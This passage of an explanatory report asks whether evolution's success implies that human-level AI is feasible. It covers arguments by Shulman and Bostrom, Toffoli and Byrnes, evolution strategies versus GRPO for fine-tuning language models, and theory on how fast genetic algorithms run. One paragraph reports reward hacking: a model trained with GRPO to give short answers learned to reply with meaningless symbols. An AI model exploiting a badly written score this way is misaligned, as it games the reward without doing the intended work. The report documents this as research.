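In their versions of the argument, Moravec and Chalmers do not specify whether engineers would copy evolution's method. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore divided the argument in two. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution's success suggests the problem cannot be very hard, whatever method engineers choose. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers can succeed by rerunning evolution on fast computers.

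| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Historical fact | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
| What it implies about evolution | Producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution | The same |
| Step to engineers | What was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers | Computers will soon be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the selection that such a process involved |
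| Step to a forecast | What is not extremely difficult for engineers will probably happen before too long | None needed |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long, by some method | Genetic algorithms will produce human-level AI before long |

Both forms depend on the claim that human intelligence was not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life evolve human-level intelligence. But workable designs might instead be so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces one. We can't tell which is true from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth, because intelligent beings would find that it had evolved on their own planet in either case. If intelligence was hard to evolve, both forms are weakened, because evolution's success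 wouldn't show that the problem is easy, and a programmer who wanted to repeat it might have to simulate a vast number of planets to succeed once.

The forms differ in what they require after that. Rerunning evolution requires enough computing power, but not an understanding of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a straightforward rerun would be far out of reach even after another century of chips improving at their usual pace. Without large savings in computing power, they wrote, one has to rely on the argument from problem difficulty instead. That argument replaces the estimate of computing power with a judgment about engineers, which is much harder to check.

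### From "not hard for evolution" to "not hard for engineers"

Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant the last step of the argument from problem difficulty, that engineers will soon do whatever is not extremely difficult for them. They were less willing to grant that a task evolution managed without great luck must also be manageable for people. One might believe this out of optimism about human problem-solving in general, or about the ability of AI researchers to find clever new methods. But this optimism needs separate evidence, because the evolutionary record shows what selection can do and provides almost no evidence about what engineers can do.

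If we are so optimistic about AI researchers that we expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, it hardly matters whether intelligence was one of those problems. Shulman and Bostrom call the evolutionary argument "otiose", or unnecessary, in that case.

A made-up example shows how narrow the useful range is. Suppose that three people each think it equally likely that intelligence was hard or not hard for evolution to produce. Then all three become convinced that it was not hard. How far their forecasts move depends on what they already believed about engineers:

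| View of engineers | Chance they build AI if it was hard for evolution | Chance if it was not hard | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Moderate | 20% | 90% | 55% | 90% |
| Optimist | 95% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

Only someone with a moderate view learns much from evolution about whether intelligence can be engineered. On this view, engineers and evolution have roughly the same strengths, so engineers can usually do what evolution did without great luck and usually cannot do what was extremely hard for evolution. Moravec gave a reason to think so when he described evolution and technology as basically one process, but the comparison is loose. A fair test would compare how evolution and engineers did on many problems that both have worked on. Flight is a single case, and the result changed when a better aircraft was added to the comparison.

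Chalmers acknowledged that, up to 2010, every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and a long series of optimistic predictions had ended in disappointment. Evolution is also easy to underrate because it is blind. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. It isn't obvious that a few thousand clever researchers could match a search of that size.

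### What an engineer could avoid

The usual answer is that most of evolution was wasted as a search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several of its inefficiencies and think that a programmer using evolutionary algorithms could avoid them fairly easily.

Most selection had nothing to do with intelligence. A large part may have gone into the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, which engineers can skip because their computers run on electricity. Selection also went into contests between immune systems and parasites, where each side had to keep adapting just to keep up with the other. According to unsigned comments on Moravec's essay, life apparently spent most of its history in simple forms, perhaps as single cells that did not yet reproduce sexually.

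Selection did not always favour intelligence, even where it was useful. A better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and these disadvantages may outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its extra capacity to learn. When selection for intelligence is weak, an improvement spreads slowly through the population, so later improvements that depend on it have fewer chances to become established.

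Evolution also produces the same lethal mutations again and again, and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects. A programmer could record which mutations are lethal and which have similar effects. Evolution can also get stuck on a local optimum, where an engineer might notice the problem and make the search explore more widely, or provide a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder. An engineer could probably judge a candidate without simulating its whole life, and could design an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning rather than quick reflexes.

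These savings are plausible, but some may be smaller than they look. Selecting directly for intelligence could remove the ancestors that lead to it, like the flatworm in Stanley's example, so some of the selection for other traits may have been necessary. Designing a smooth series of tests also requires knowing the intermediate steps, which nobody yet does. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings would be large but found no good basis for estimating them, and doubted they would be enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeed.

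### Success without evolution

Since Shulman and Bostrom wrote, engineers have made great progress towards human-level AI by training neural networks with gradient descent. People still disagree about whether they have reached it, or how soon they will. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that, as of early 2026, the latest large survey of experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Prediction markets and forecasts from trends in computing power centred on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected general AI within one to four years. Part of the disagreement was about definitions, but Sarma and colleagues noted that people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different answers.

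If gradient descent produces human-level AI, the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty will be true, since that conclusion allows any method. The conclusion of the argument from evolutionary algorithms would still be unproven. Chalmers listed machine learning and artificial evolution as separate routes to AI, and success with one does not show that the other works.

Success would not show that the argument from problem difficulty was good, either. Engineers might succeed because intelligence was never a very hard problem, as Moravec believed, or because gradient descent is effective enough to solve problems on which evolution needed extraordinary luck. In both cases the optimist in the table would have made a good forecast without knowing anything about evolution. Once engineers have built an intelligent system, that system is much better evidence that they can build one than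 anything in the history of life.

The success of language models is poor evidence that intelligence was not hard to evolve, because the models learned from human writing, and natural selection worked without any comparable source.

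## The case for learning and design over evolution

Evolutionary algorithms have contributed little to the AI systems that come closest to human-level intelligence. Some critics of the evolutionary route gave reasons to expect this well before language models became capable.

### Fixed goals and arms races

By the end of the 1990s, genetic algorithms had only a modest place in engineering. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, thought the cause was more basic than the slow computers and experimental software that supporters could blame. Natural selection has no set goal, so it can succeed in many different ways. The cheetah looks designed for speed, but stealth or a different metabolism might have served it as well. A breeder who insists on speed rules out most of the ways evolution could have succeeded. An engineer's client also insists on something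 particular, so Toffoli thought it a mistake to expect evolution to do as well in engineering as it does in the wild.

His main example is a camera. An engineer who wants to evolve one needs a fitness function that meets three demands:

1. It has to reward the intermediate steps towards a camera in a sensible order, so that selection always has something to act on.
2. It must not reward objects that look like a camera but don't work.
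3. Writing it has to take much less knowledge and effort than designing the camera directly.

To meet the first two demands, the engineer has to describe what a camera might look like and how to make one, and by then most of the design work is done. Toffoli thought the more ambitious uses of genetic algorithms tended to fail the third demand for this reason. In simpler uses, such as ordering the cities on a salesman's route, the score is easy to write, but other search methods may work just as well.

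Toffoli also offered an explanation of why nature does better. When the environment changes slowly, species change only slightly, and when it changes too much at once, they die out. Evolution is fastest when organisms themselves keep changing the conditions. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light and leaves more offspring, which makes the whole forest taller, so the next successful tree must be taller still. The standard never rises faster than the trees can meet it. Toffoli thought that such arms races might account for most evolutionary change. An engineer with a fixed specification cannot use them. POET gives up the fixed specification and imitates them by making its courses harder as its walkers improve.

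Toffoli argued from principle and said that he was not making an empirical assessment. The difficulty he identified is real, but it affects any method that works towards a fixed score, including gradient descent. Language models succeeded with such a score, which measures how well they predict the next word of a text. A programmer can write it without knowing any grammar or arithmetic, and it rewards small improvements from the start. It does less well on the second demand, since a model can produce text that looks right but is false.

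### The genome as source code

Many people who never use evolutionary algorithms still compare AI training to evolution. In their comparison, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection and the trained model to a human brain. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposed a different one. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

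| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for the model and its training |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

Evolution doesn't belong in this table because engineers write the code instead, and learning produces most of what the code doesn't specify. Byrnes notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections. The genome therefore can't list what an adult knows, and Byrnes thinks people learn nearly all of it during their lives.

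Byrnes was arguing against a forecast with three features: an automated search finds a learning algorithm; the search does most of the design work, so nobody understands how the algorithm learns; and the algorithm can then keep learning without the search. He thought AGI might well involve any two of these features, but he did not expect all three together.

One of Byrnes's reasons was the record of engineers who have copied nature. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and tested their ideas, and none of them ran an automated search over body plans. People had also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Byrnes thought this was because automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier fits this description, since a computer can run one thousands of times a second and it has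 to capture a great many details about what things look like. A learning algorithm doesn't, since it can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rests on a few simple ideas, such as that something seen once will probably appear again.

Time is another obstacle. Byrnes expected a single trial to take at least weeks or months if every candidate had to learn about the world from scratch before it could be scored. A search with so few results cannot produce anything complicated, and programmers would not wait decades for it. They would work out why each attempt failed and change the code, much like the experimenter Turing imagined. Byrnes also thought that an algorithm nobody understood would run many times more slowly than one written to suit the hardware. A commenter on his essay disagreed, estimating that the slowdown would likely be well under tenfold.

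Advocates of evolution can reply that natural selection produced the genome, so if the genome is source code, an evolutionary algorithm can search for source code too. Another commenter made this case, citing Clune's AI-generating algorithms, AutoML-Zero and 2021 work by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which a search over learning rules rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method. Byrnes answered that the search had supplied only one formula, which he calculated contained at most 104 bits of information, about as much as thirteen typed characters. People had written the code around it, which he guessed ran to thousands of lines. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a search space that included known methods.

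This is a good answer to the claim that evolution has already done the main design work. It doesn't show that evolution never could, and Byrnes allowed that AGI might be only a few such searches away. He had more trouble with GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had written that ability into it. Byrnes doubted that this was the right kind of learning for AGI, because the model could not keep building on new knowledge without further training. GPT-3's ability has become a stronger objection to his argument as language models have learned to work with much longer prompts. But gradient descent produced that ability, so the example weakens the case for human design more than it helps the case for evolution.

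### Gradients and random trials

Gradient descent and evolution strategies both change a network's weights in small steps to improve a score, but they differ in how much information each step provides.

Gradient descent finds how each weight affects the error by running the network on some data and then working backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus. This backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, and it gives the direction in which to adjust every weight, however many there are.

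An evolution strategy only runs the network forwards. It makes n randomly altered copies, scores each copy once and combines the results:

g = (1/(nσ)) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ is the list of current weights. For copy i, the program draws a list of random numbers, εᵢ, one for each weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number σ sets the size of the changes, so θ + σεᵢ is the altered copy and F(θ + σεᵢ) is its score. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all n copies. The answer, g, also has one number for each weight, and the program moves θ a small step in that direction. On average, g points in the direction that most quickly raises the mean score over small random changes to θ.

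In an example network with two weights, raising the first by 1 adds 3 points to the score, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 1 point. A backward pass gives the exact answer, (3, −1). Two copies with σ = 0.1 and the random lists (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) gain 0.05 and 0.25 points. When the formula uses these gains instead of the full scores, a common way to reduce noise, it gives g = (1.375, 0.875). The second number has the wrong sign because both copies happened to raise the second weight, and the formula attributed to it gains that came from the first.

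More trials would correct this, because the accidents average out. The number needed depends on how many weights affect the score. Suppose each of these weights has one ideal value, and the score falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. Gradient descent can then reach the ideal in a single step of the right size. If k weights affect the score, an evolution strategy that tries n tiny changes and then takes a step of the best size will on average reduce the squared distance to (k + 1)/(n + k + 1) of what it was.

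| Weights in the network | Weights that affect the score | Trials | Squared distance left after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,010 | 9% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 30 | 9% |

With 1,000 weights that matter, the evolution strategy needs over 300 times as many trials to make the same progress as with two. But the size of the network makes no difference in itself. In the last row, nearly a billion weights wander at random with each update and the score doesn't suffer. (Something else might, if another ability of the network depends on those weights.)

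Evolution strategies also appear mathematically closer to gradient descent than their name suggests. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that if σ shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows, the average update approaches the gradient itself. If σ shrinks too slowly, the update can grow without limit. In a large network, then, a stable evolution strategy is roughly gradient descent with a noisy and computationally demanding measurement of the gradient. The No Free Lunch theorems state that no search method is best when averaged over all possible problems, but gradient descent can still be better on the problems for which gradients are available.

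### Games, walking robots and small networks

Evolution had a better chance of competing in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, because the gradient there is itself a noisy estimate. In 2017 Tim Salimans and others at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train networks that played Atari video games and controlled simulated walking bodies. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, but that the evolution strategy needed more experience to reach them. Also in 2017, a team at Uber AI Labs had encouraging results with a genetic algorithm that used mutation but no crossover, on networks of up to about four million weights.

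These methods used large populations. Qiu and colleagues say OpenAI used a population of 10,000, though Sarkar and colleagues put the maximum at 1,440. In 2017, researchers at Uber AI Labs, including Clune and Stanley, found that an evolution strategy could approximate ordinary gradient descent on an image-recognition network of about three million weights if the population was large enough. But a genetic algorithm used in 2024 to adjust about 9.5 million weights of a language-processing network did worse than a standard gradient method. Many people assumed that these methods could not optimize models with billions of weights.

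### Fine-tuning language models

Qiu and colleagues challenged that assumption by using an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models, or train finished models further for a particular purpose. They changed every weight in seven models, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, and used only 30 altered copies per update. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

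The researchers compared the evolution strategy with two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, PPO and the more recent GRPO. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and gradient descent then makes the better-than-average answers more likely. PPO usually needs a second network to estimate how good each answer is likely to be. All methods got the same number of scored attempts. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with the evolution strategy, about 21 with GRPO and 17.9 with PPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with the evolution strategy but never got above 0.5% with the other methods.

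A replication soon cast doubt on the comparison. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution-strategy code against a different implementation of GRPO, on two small models and four tasks, with 200 training examples for each task. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The two groups' results for Countdown on the models they had in common show where they disagree:

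| Model | Method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | GRPO, best result | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Evolution strategy | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | GRPO, best result | 14.5% | 37.6% |

The evolution strategy did about as well as in the original experiment on one model and better on the other, but GRPO improved much more. This suggests the original comparison understated what GRPO can do, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good GRPO settings for each model. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible causes. They also describe the gap between the methods as 3 to 4 points, which fits most of their results but not Llama on Countdown, where the gap was 22 points.

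The more serious finding was that the evolution strategy made a model worse at other tasks. As a Qwen model trained on Countdown, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. The score stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting values as GRPO had, as one would expect if most of the weights were drifting at random, as in the last row of the earlier table.

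Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, disputed the conclusion about forgetting. They gave both methods the same amount of computation and trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on larger sets of mathematics problems. The evolution strategy again moved the weights much further, by a factor of 41 to 44, but the models mostly kept their other abilities. Undoing the smaller changes (about nine in ten of all changes in most models) did little harm to performance on the task. Ba and colleagues think the earlier models had overfitted their 200 examples. Both explanations may be partly right, since random drift that is harmless in one run could damage something useful in another.

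They also found that the better method depends on how many attempts the model gets. On four mathematics benchmarks, one model's average success on a single attempt rose from 47.7% to 52.9% with GRPO and to 49.9% with the evolution strategy. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 77.4% to 78.0% with GRPO and to 78.9% with the evolution strategy. In the tests on easier training data, GRPO often reduced success over many attempts, apparently because it concentrates on a narrower range of answers. These differences are small, and GRPO was still better for a user who wants one good answer.

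### Why thirty copies can be enough

Thirty trials can be surprisingly informative about billions of weights, most likely because few directions matter in fine-tuning. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites an analysis by Liang and colleagues which found that the score curves in only a few directions around a trained model. The number of trials needed then depends on those directions and hardly at all on the size of the network. Ba and colleagues found supporting evidence when they varied the population size. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, 16 copies did clearly worse than 64, but in models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, 16 copies did almost as well.

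Training from scratch is much harder. Sarkar and colleagues tried it with EGGROLL, a faster kind of evolution strategy. An ordinary evolution strategy draws a separate random number for every weight in every copy of the model. EGGROLL draws two short lists of random numbers for each block of weights and multiplies them together to produce the changes. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and the copies can share most of the calculation. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations. The shortcut seems to lose little. Using a simplified model of the score, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates that it adds 0.098% to the variance of the estimate at this width.

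With EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues trained a very small language model from random weights, using up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per update. It predicted text slightly better than a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, with an error of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58. But training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The comparison was also fairly easy to win, because the other network was trained with plain gradient descent rather than the refined versions most laboratories use.

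An evolution strategy needed 30 copies to adjust a model with billions of weights that gradient descent had already trained, but used over a million to train a tiny model from scratch. The fine-tuning results are good evidence that evolution strategies can be useful for fine-tuning a trained model, but little evidence that evolution could have produced that model in the first place.

### Where evolution keeps an advantage

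Evolution strategies have a clear advantage when part of the system has no gradient. Reinforcement learning can use a score that has no gradient, such as whether an answer is right, but it normally needs gradients inside the model, while an evolution strategy does not. The small language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch used only whole numbers, which rules out ordinary gradient descent. They also suggest training networks together with conventional programs for memory or calculation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model to report accurately whether it knows an answer. The score depends on how the answer and the report fit together, which is awkward for methods that train on individual examples, but an evolution strategy can score the pair as a whole.

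The work is also easy to divide among machines. Each machine can recreate all the random lists from shared seeds, so the machines only have to send each other scores, whereas gradient descent has to pass gradients between them. Skipping the backward pass also saves memory. In one experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, a single GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL and 64 with GRPO. Given the same hardware and time, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. They also used EGGROLL to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights, which raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. They had no GRPO result to compare with this because GRPO needed too much memory. Kaya and Hashemi later improved on EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings by scoring each random change once instead of twice.

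Long delays before a reward may also favour evolution. In reinforcement learning the model chooses each word partly at random, and the only evidence of which choices helped is a single score at the end. An evolution strategy changes the weights at random once, before the answer begins, so a longer answer adds no further randomness. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the difficulty of exploring through actions grows with the fourth power of task length, while the difficulty of exploring through weights grows with the square of the number of weights. On that analysis evolution is best suited to long tasks and small networks, though the fine-tuning results suggest that the number of weights matters less than the analysis implies. Qiu and colleagues think their method does well because it smooths out a jagged landscape of scores, but acknowledge that they have no direct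 evidence for this yet.

The same smoothing might make it harder for a model to exploit a badly written score. When Qiu and colleagues used GRPO to reward a model with 7 billion weights for short answers, it sometimes learned to reply with a few meaningless symbols, unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. This did not happen in any run with the evolution strategy, even without a penalty. They attribute the difference to the evolution strategy rewarding a whole neighbourhood of similar models, so a trick that stops working after a slight change to the weights adds little to the score. A trick that survived small changes would still score well. The experiment covered one model and one task, with four runs for each setting.

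## How fast evolutionary search can go

A search that would eventually succeed is useless if it takes a trillion years. The time an evolutionary algorithm needs varies enormously with the problem. For strings of 100 bits, mathematicians have proved that some problems take about a thousand trials and others take more trials than there are atoms in the visible universe. In the 1970s, Holland made the best-known early attempt at a general theory of how long such searches take.

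### The schema theorem

Holland analysed the search using schemas, which are templates that each describe a set of strings. The schema xxxx11 covers every six-bit string that ends in two ones, because an x can be either digit. Any six-bit string fits 64 schemas, since each of its positions can either keep its digit or become an x. Scoring one string therefore gives a little evidence about 64 schemas at once. Holland called this implicit parallelism and thought it made genetic algorithms powerful.

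His schema theorem gives a minimum for the number of strings that will fit a schema in the next generation, on average:

N′ ≥ N × (f/a) × [1 − c × d/(L − 1) − u × o]

N is the number of strings that fit the schema now, and N′ is the expected number in the next generation. The average score of the strings that fit is f, and the average score of the whole population is a, so f/a is the schema's advantage on the roulette wheel. The part in square brackets accounts for crossover and mutation breaking up the schema. L is the length of a string, which crossover can cut in L − 1 places, and c is the probability that two parents cross over. The distance from the schema's first fixed position to its last is d, which is also the number of places where a cut could break it up. The schema has o fixed positions, and mutation flips each one with probability u.

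In the OneMax population from the start of this report, only B, 001111, fits xxxx11. B scores 4 and the average is 2.5, so f/a is 1.6. The two fixed positions are next to each other, so d is 1. With c at 0.7 and u at 0.001, the bracket is 0.858 and the minimum is about 1.37, so the schema should spread. The schema xx1xx1 also fits only B, so its f/a is also 1.6, but a crossover cut at any of three points can break it. Its bracket is 0.578 and its minimum is 0.92, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will spread.

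Copies of a compact schema that kept its advantage would multiply exponentially. This suggested the building-block hypothesis, which holds that a genetic algorithm works well when short schemas with few fixed positions and high scores can combine into larger schemas with even higher scores (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1994, *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*).

The theorem doesn't establish the hypothesis. It covers a single generation, and a good schema's advantage rarely lasts, because the average score rises as good schemas spread. It also covers only the number of copies of an existing schema that survive, whereas the hypothesis is about crossover making new combinations. And because the theorem is true of every fitness function, including the altered OneMax problem in which a population can get stuck at 000000, it can't explain why a genetic algorithm succeeds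 on easy problems.

### The Royal Road

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed a problem, the Royal Road, that should have suited a genetic algorithm perfectly. A genome has 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all ones adds 8 points to the score and an incomplete block adds nothing, so the best string scores 64. The blocks are ready-made building blocks that crossover only has to combine. The researchers expected hill climbers to do badly, because a hill climber has to get all eight bits in a block right before its score changes.

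Mitchell and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm and three hill climbers 200 times each, and counted how many strings each method had to score before it found the best one:

| Method | Average number of strings scored |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Hill climber that tries every one-bit change and takes the best improvement | Never succeeded within 256,000 |
| Hill climber that takes each improvement as it finds it | Never succeeded within 256,000 |
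| Hill climber that flips one random bit and keeps the result unless it is worse | 6,179 |

The simplest hill climber was about ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm. It succeeded where the other two hill climbers failed because it accepts changes that don't affect the score, so it can move across flat parts of the landscape until it happens to complete a block. The other two start again from a new random string whenever they can't find an improvement.

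The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of what the researchers called hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, its descendants soon take over the population, carrying copies of the rest of the string, including its zeros. Once nearly every member has those zeros, crossover can't replace them. Hitchhiking was worst in blocks close to the completed one, because crossover seldom separates them from it.

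Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how fast the process could be if it worked as Holland imagined. Their idealised genetic algorithm generates random strings and immediately adds any completed block to a saved string. By their formula, it would need only about 700 trials on this problem. But the algorithm must be given the target blocks in advance, and anyone who had those could write down the answer without a search.

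They then changed the problem to suit the genetic algorithm better. The new version had 128 bits, rewarded combinations of blocks at several levels, and gave only small increases in score, so that no string could take over the population too quickly. The genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber and much faster, though neither method reached the fourth within a million trials. So the building-block hypothesis can describe what happens if the programmer balances selection, mutation and crossover carefully. Mitchell and Forrest concluded in *Fitness Landscapes*, a later summary, that the hypothesis alone was not enough to identify the problems that suit a genetic algorithm.

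### Counting ones and crossing gaps

Later researchers got firmer results by studying simpler algorithms. The simplest has one parent and makes one child at a time by copying the parent and flipping each bit with probability 1/n, where n is the number of bits. The child replaces the parent unless it scores lower.

This algorithm's expected time on OneMax is easy to estimate. Suppose an n-bit string has k zeros. The chance of flipping a particular zero and nothing else is about 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of an improvement is about k/(en) and the average wait is about en/k trials. Adding up the waits for every zero gives roughly e × n × ln n trials. For 100 bits this is about 1,250 trials. The last zero alone takes about 270 of them, because nearly every mutation misses it or flips other bits too.

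Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, worked out the smaller terms this estimate omits. With these terms, as given in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), the expected time for 100 bits falls to about 1,070 trials. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of that length, so the algorithm finds the best one after testing a tiny fraction of them. *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA* (2011) proves that the main term is the same for OneMax and every other linear function, in which each bit adds its own fixed amount to the score.

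Search becomes much slower when the landscape has a gap. In Jump, a standard test problem, the score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros are left. Strings with between 1 and k − 1 zeros form the gap and score worse than all others, while the string of all ones scores best. A population easily reaches the edge of the gap. From there, mutation has to flip exactly the k remaining zeros at once, which takes on the order of n^k trials.

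Crossover offers a shortcut if two parents have their zeros in different places. Take 00111111 and 11111100, which each have two zeros. Uniform crossover copies each bit from one parent or the other at random. At four positions only one of the parents has a one, so the child has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a one at all four. For a gap of k bits, the chance is 1 in 4^k, whatever the length of the string.

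| Gap in a 100-bit string | Average trials by mutation alone | Average crossings of two such parents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 27,000 | 16 |
| 3 bits | 2.7 million | 64 |
| 5 bits | 26 billion | 1,024 |
| 10 bits | 2.5 × 10^20 | About 1 million |

At a billion trials a second, a computer would need about 26 seconds to cross the five-bit gap by mutation and nearly 8,000 years to cross the ten-bit gap. The table unfairly favors crossover, though, because it assumes the population already contains suitable parents and the algorithm picks them every time.

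### When crossover helps

Suitable parents are hard to find because a population that has gathered on one hill tends to consist of near-copies. Jansen and Wegener first proved, around 2000, that crossover could speed up the search on Jump. Their proof required crossover to be extremely rare, with a probability on the order of 1/(kn), so that mutation had time to spread the population out. For a standard genetic algorithm with a normal crossover rate, the best upper bound on the running time proved so far grows like n^(k−1), which is only about a factor of n better than for mutation alone.

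Experiments suggest that real genetic algorithms do much better than this guarantee. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024) partly explained why in *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound*. They studied a version in which each pair of parents has several children and only the best child competes for a place in the population. If the population is large enough, its members spread out almost as far as possible along the edge of the gap, and a fixed share of crossings then involves parents with no zeros in common. For wide gaps, the 4^k term in the table then accounts for most of the running time.

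Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, got a similar speed-up by frequently choosing the two most different members of the population as parents. Crossover made the population more diverse, although many researchers had believed that it makes populations more uniform. Mutation occasionally produced a pair further apart than any before, and crossover then produced more pairs at that distance, so the population did not lose that diversity again. Their bound grows like k × 4^k × n × log n. For a five-bit gap in a 100-bit string, that is about 3 million trials, times a constant the proof does not specify.

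Crossover can help even on OneMax, where there is no gap. A mutation that changes a zero to a one in one position and a one to a zero in another leaves the score unchanged, so an algorithm without crossover gains nothing from it. But if the population keeps both the parent and the mutant, crossing them can produce a string with the gain and without the loss. Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, proved that crossover reduces the main term of the running time from e × n × ln n to at most half that, for a broad class of genetic algorithms with moderately sized populations that avoid keeping duplicates. This supports a modest version of the building-block hypothesis, with single bits as the blocks.

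The selection method can also make an evolutionary algorithm slow, even on an easy landscape. Sudholt describes proofs that the Simple GA, which selects parents by roulette wheel and replaces the whole population each generation, needs exponential time on OneMax, even with crossover. When every string in the population has about 60 ones out of 100, a string with 61 is only 1.7% more likely to be selected than a string with 60, so mutation destroys progress faster than selection builds it. The proofs cover only populations smaller than roughly the fourth root of the string's length, far smaller than programmers normally use.

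All these results count trials on artificial problems whose best solution the researcher already knows. They do not include the time each trial takes, which may be weeks if the candidate is a learning system. Nobody knows how many gaps lie between simple programs and intelligent ones, or how wide they are.

### No Free Lunch

Evolutionary search can also be slower than blind search. Suppose a fitness function counts zeros instead of ones, but gives its highest score to the string of all ones. The one-parent algorithm climbs to the string of all zeros, and must then flip every bit at once to reach the best string. Hwang and colleagues cite functions this hard, on which the expected time grows like n^n. For 100 bits that is 10^200 trials, while checking every string takes about 10^30.

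Wolpert and Macready, two researchers with ties to the Santa Fe Institute, proved that such failures balance the successes exactly. The basic theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, says that for any two search algorithms, a and b:

Σ P(s | f, m, a) = Σ P(s | f, m, b)

Here f is a problem, meaning a complete list of the scores of all candidates. The algorithm looks at m different candidates and finds a list of scores, s, with probability P. The symbol Σ means adding up over every possible problem. Since the two sums are equal for every s, the two algorithms perform equally well on average by any measure based on the scores, even if one of them is a random search.

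A small example shows why. There are four strings of two bits, so if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible problems. Suppose an algorithm tries the string 10 and finds that it scores 1. Eight problems are still possible. The neighbouring string 11 scores 1 in four of them and 0 in the other four, so the first score doesn't help the algorithm choose where to look next. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the general point in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007) that averaging over all problems is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently at random. On nearly all the resulting landscapes, a string next to an excellent one is no more likely to be good than any other string.

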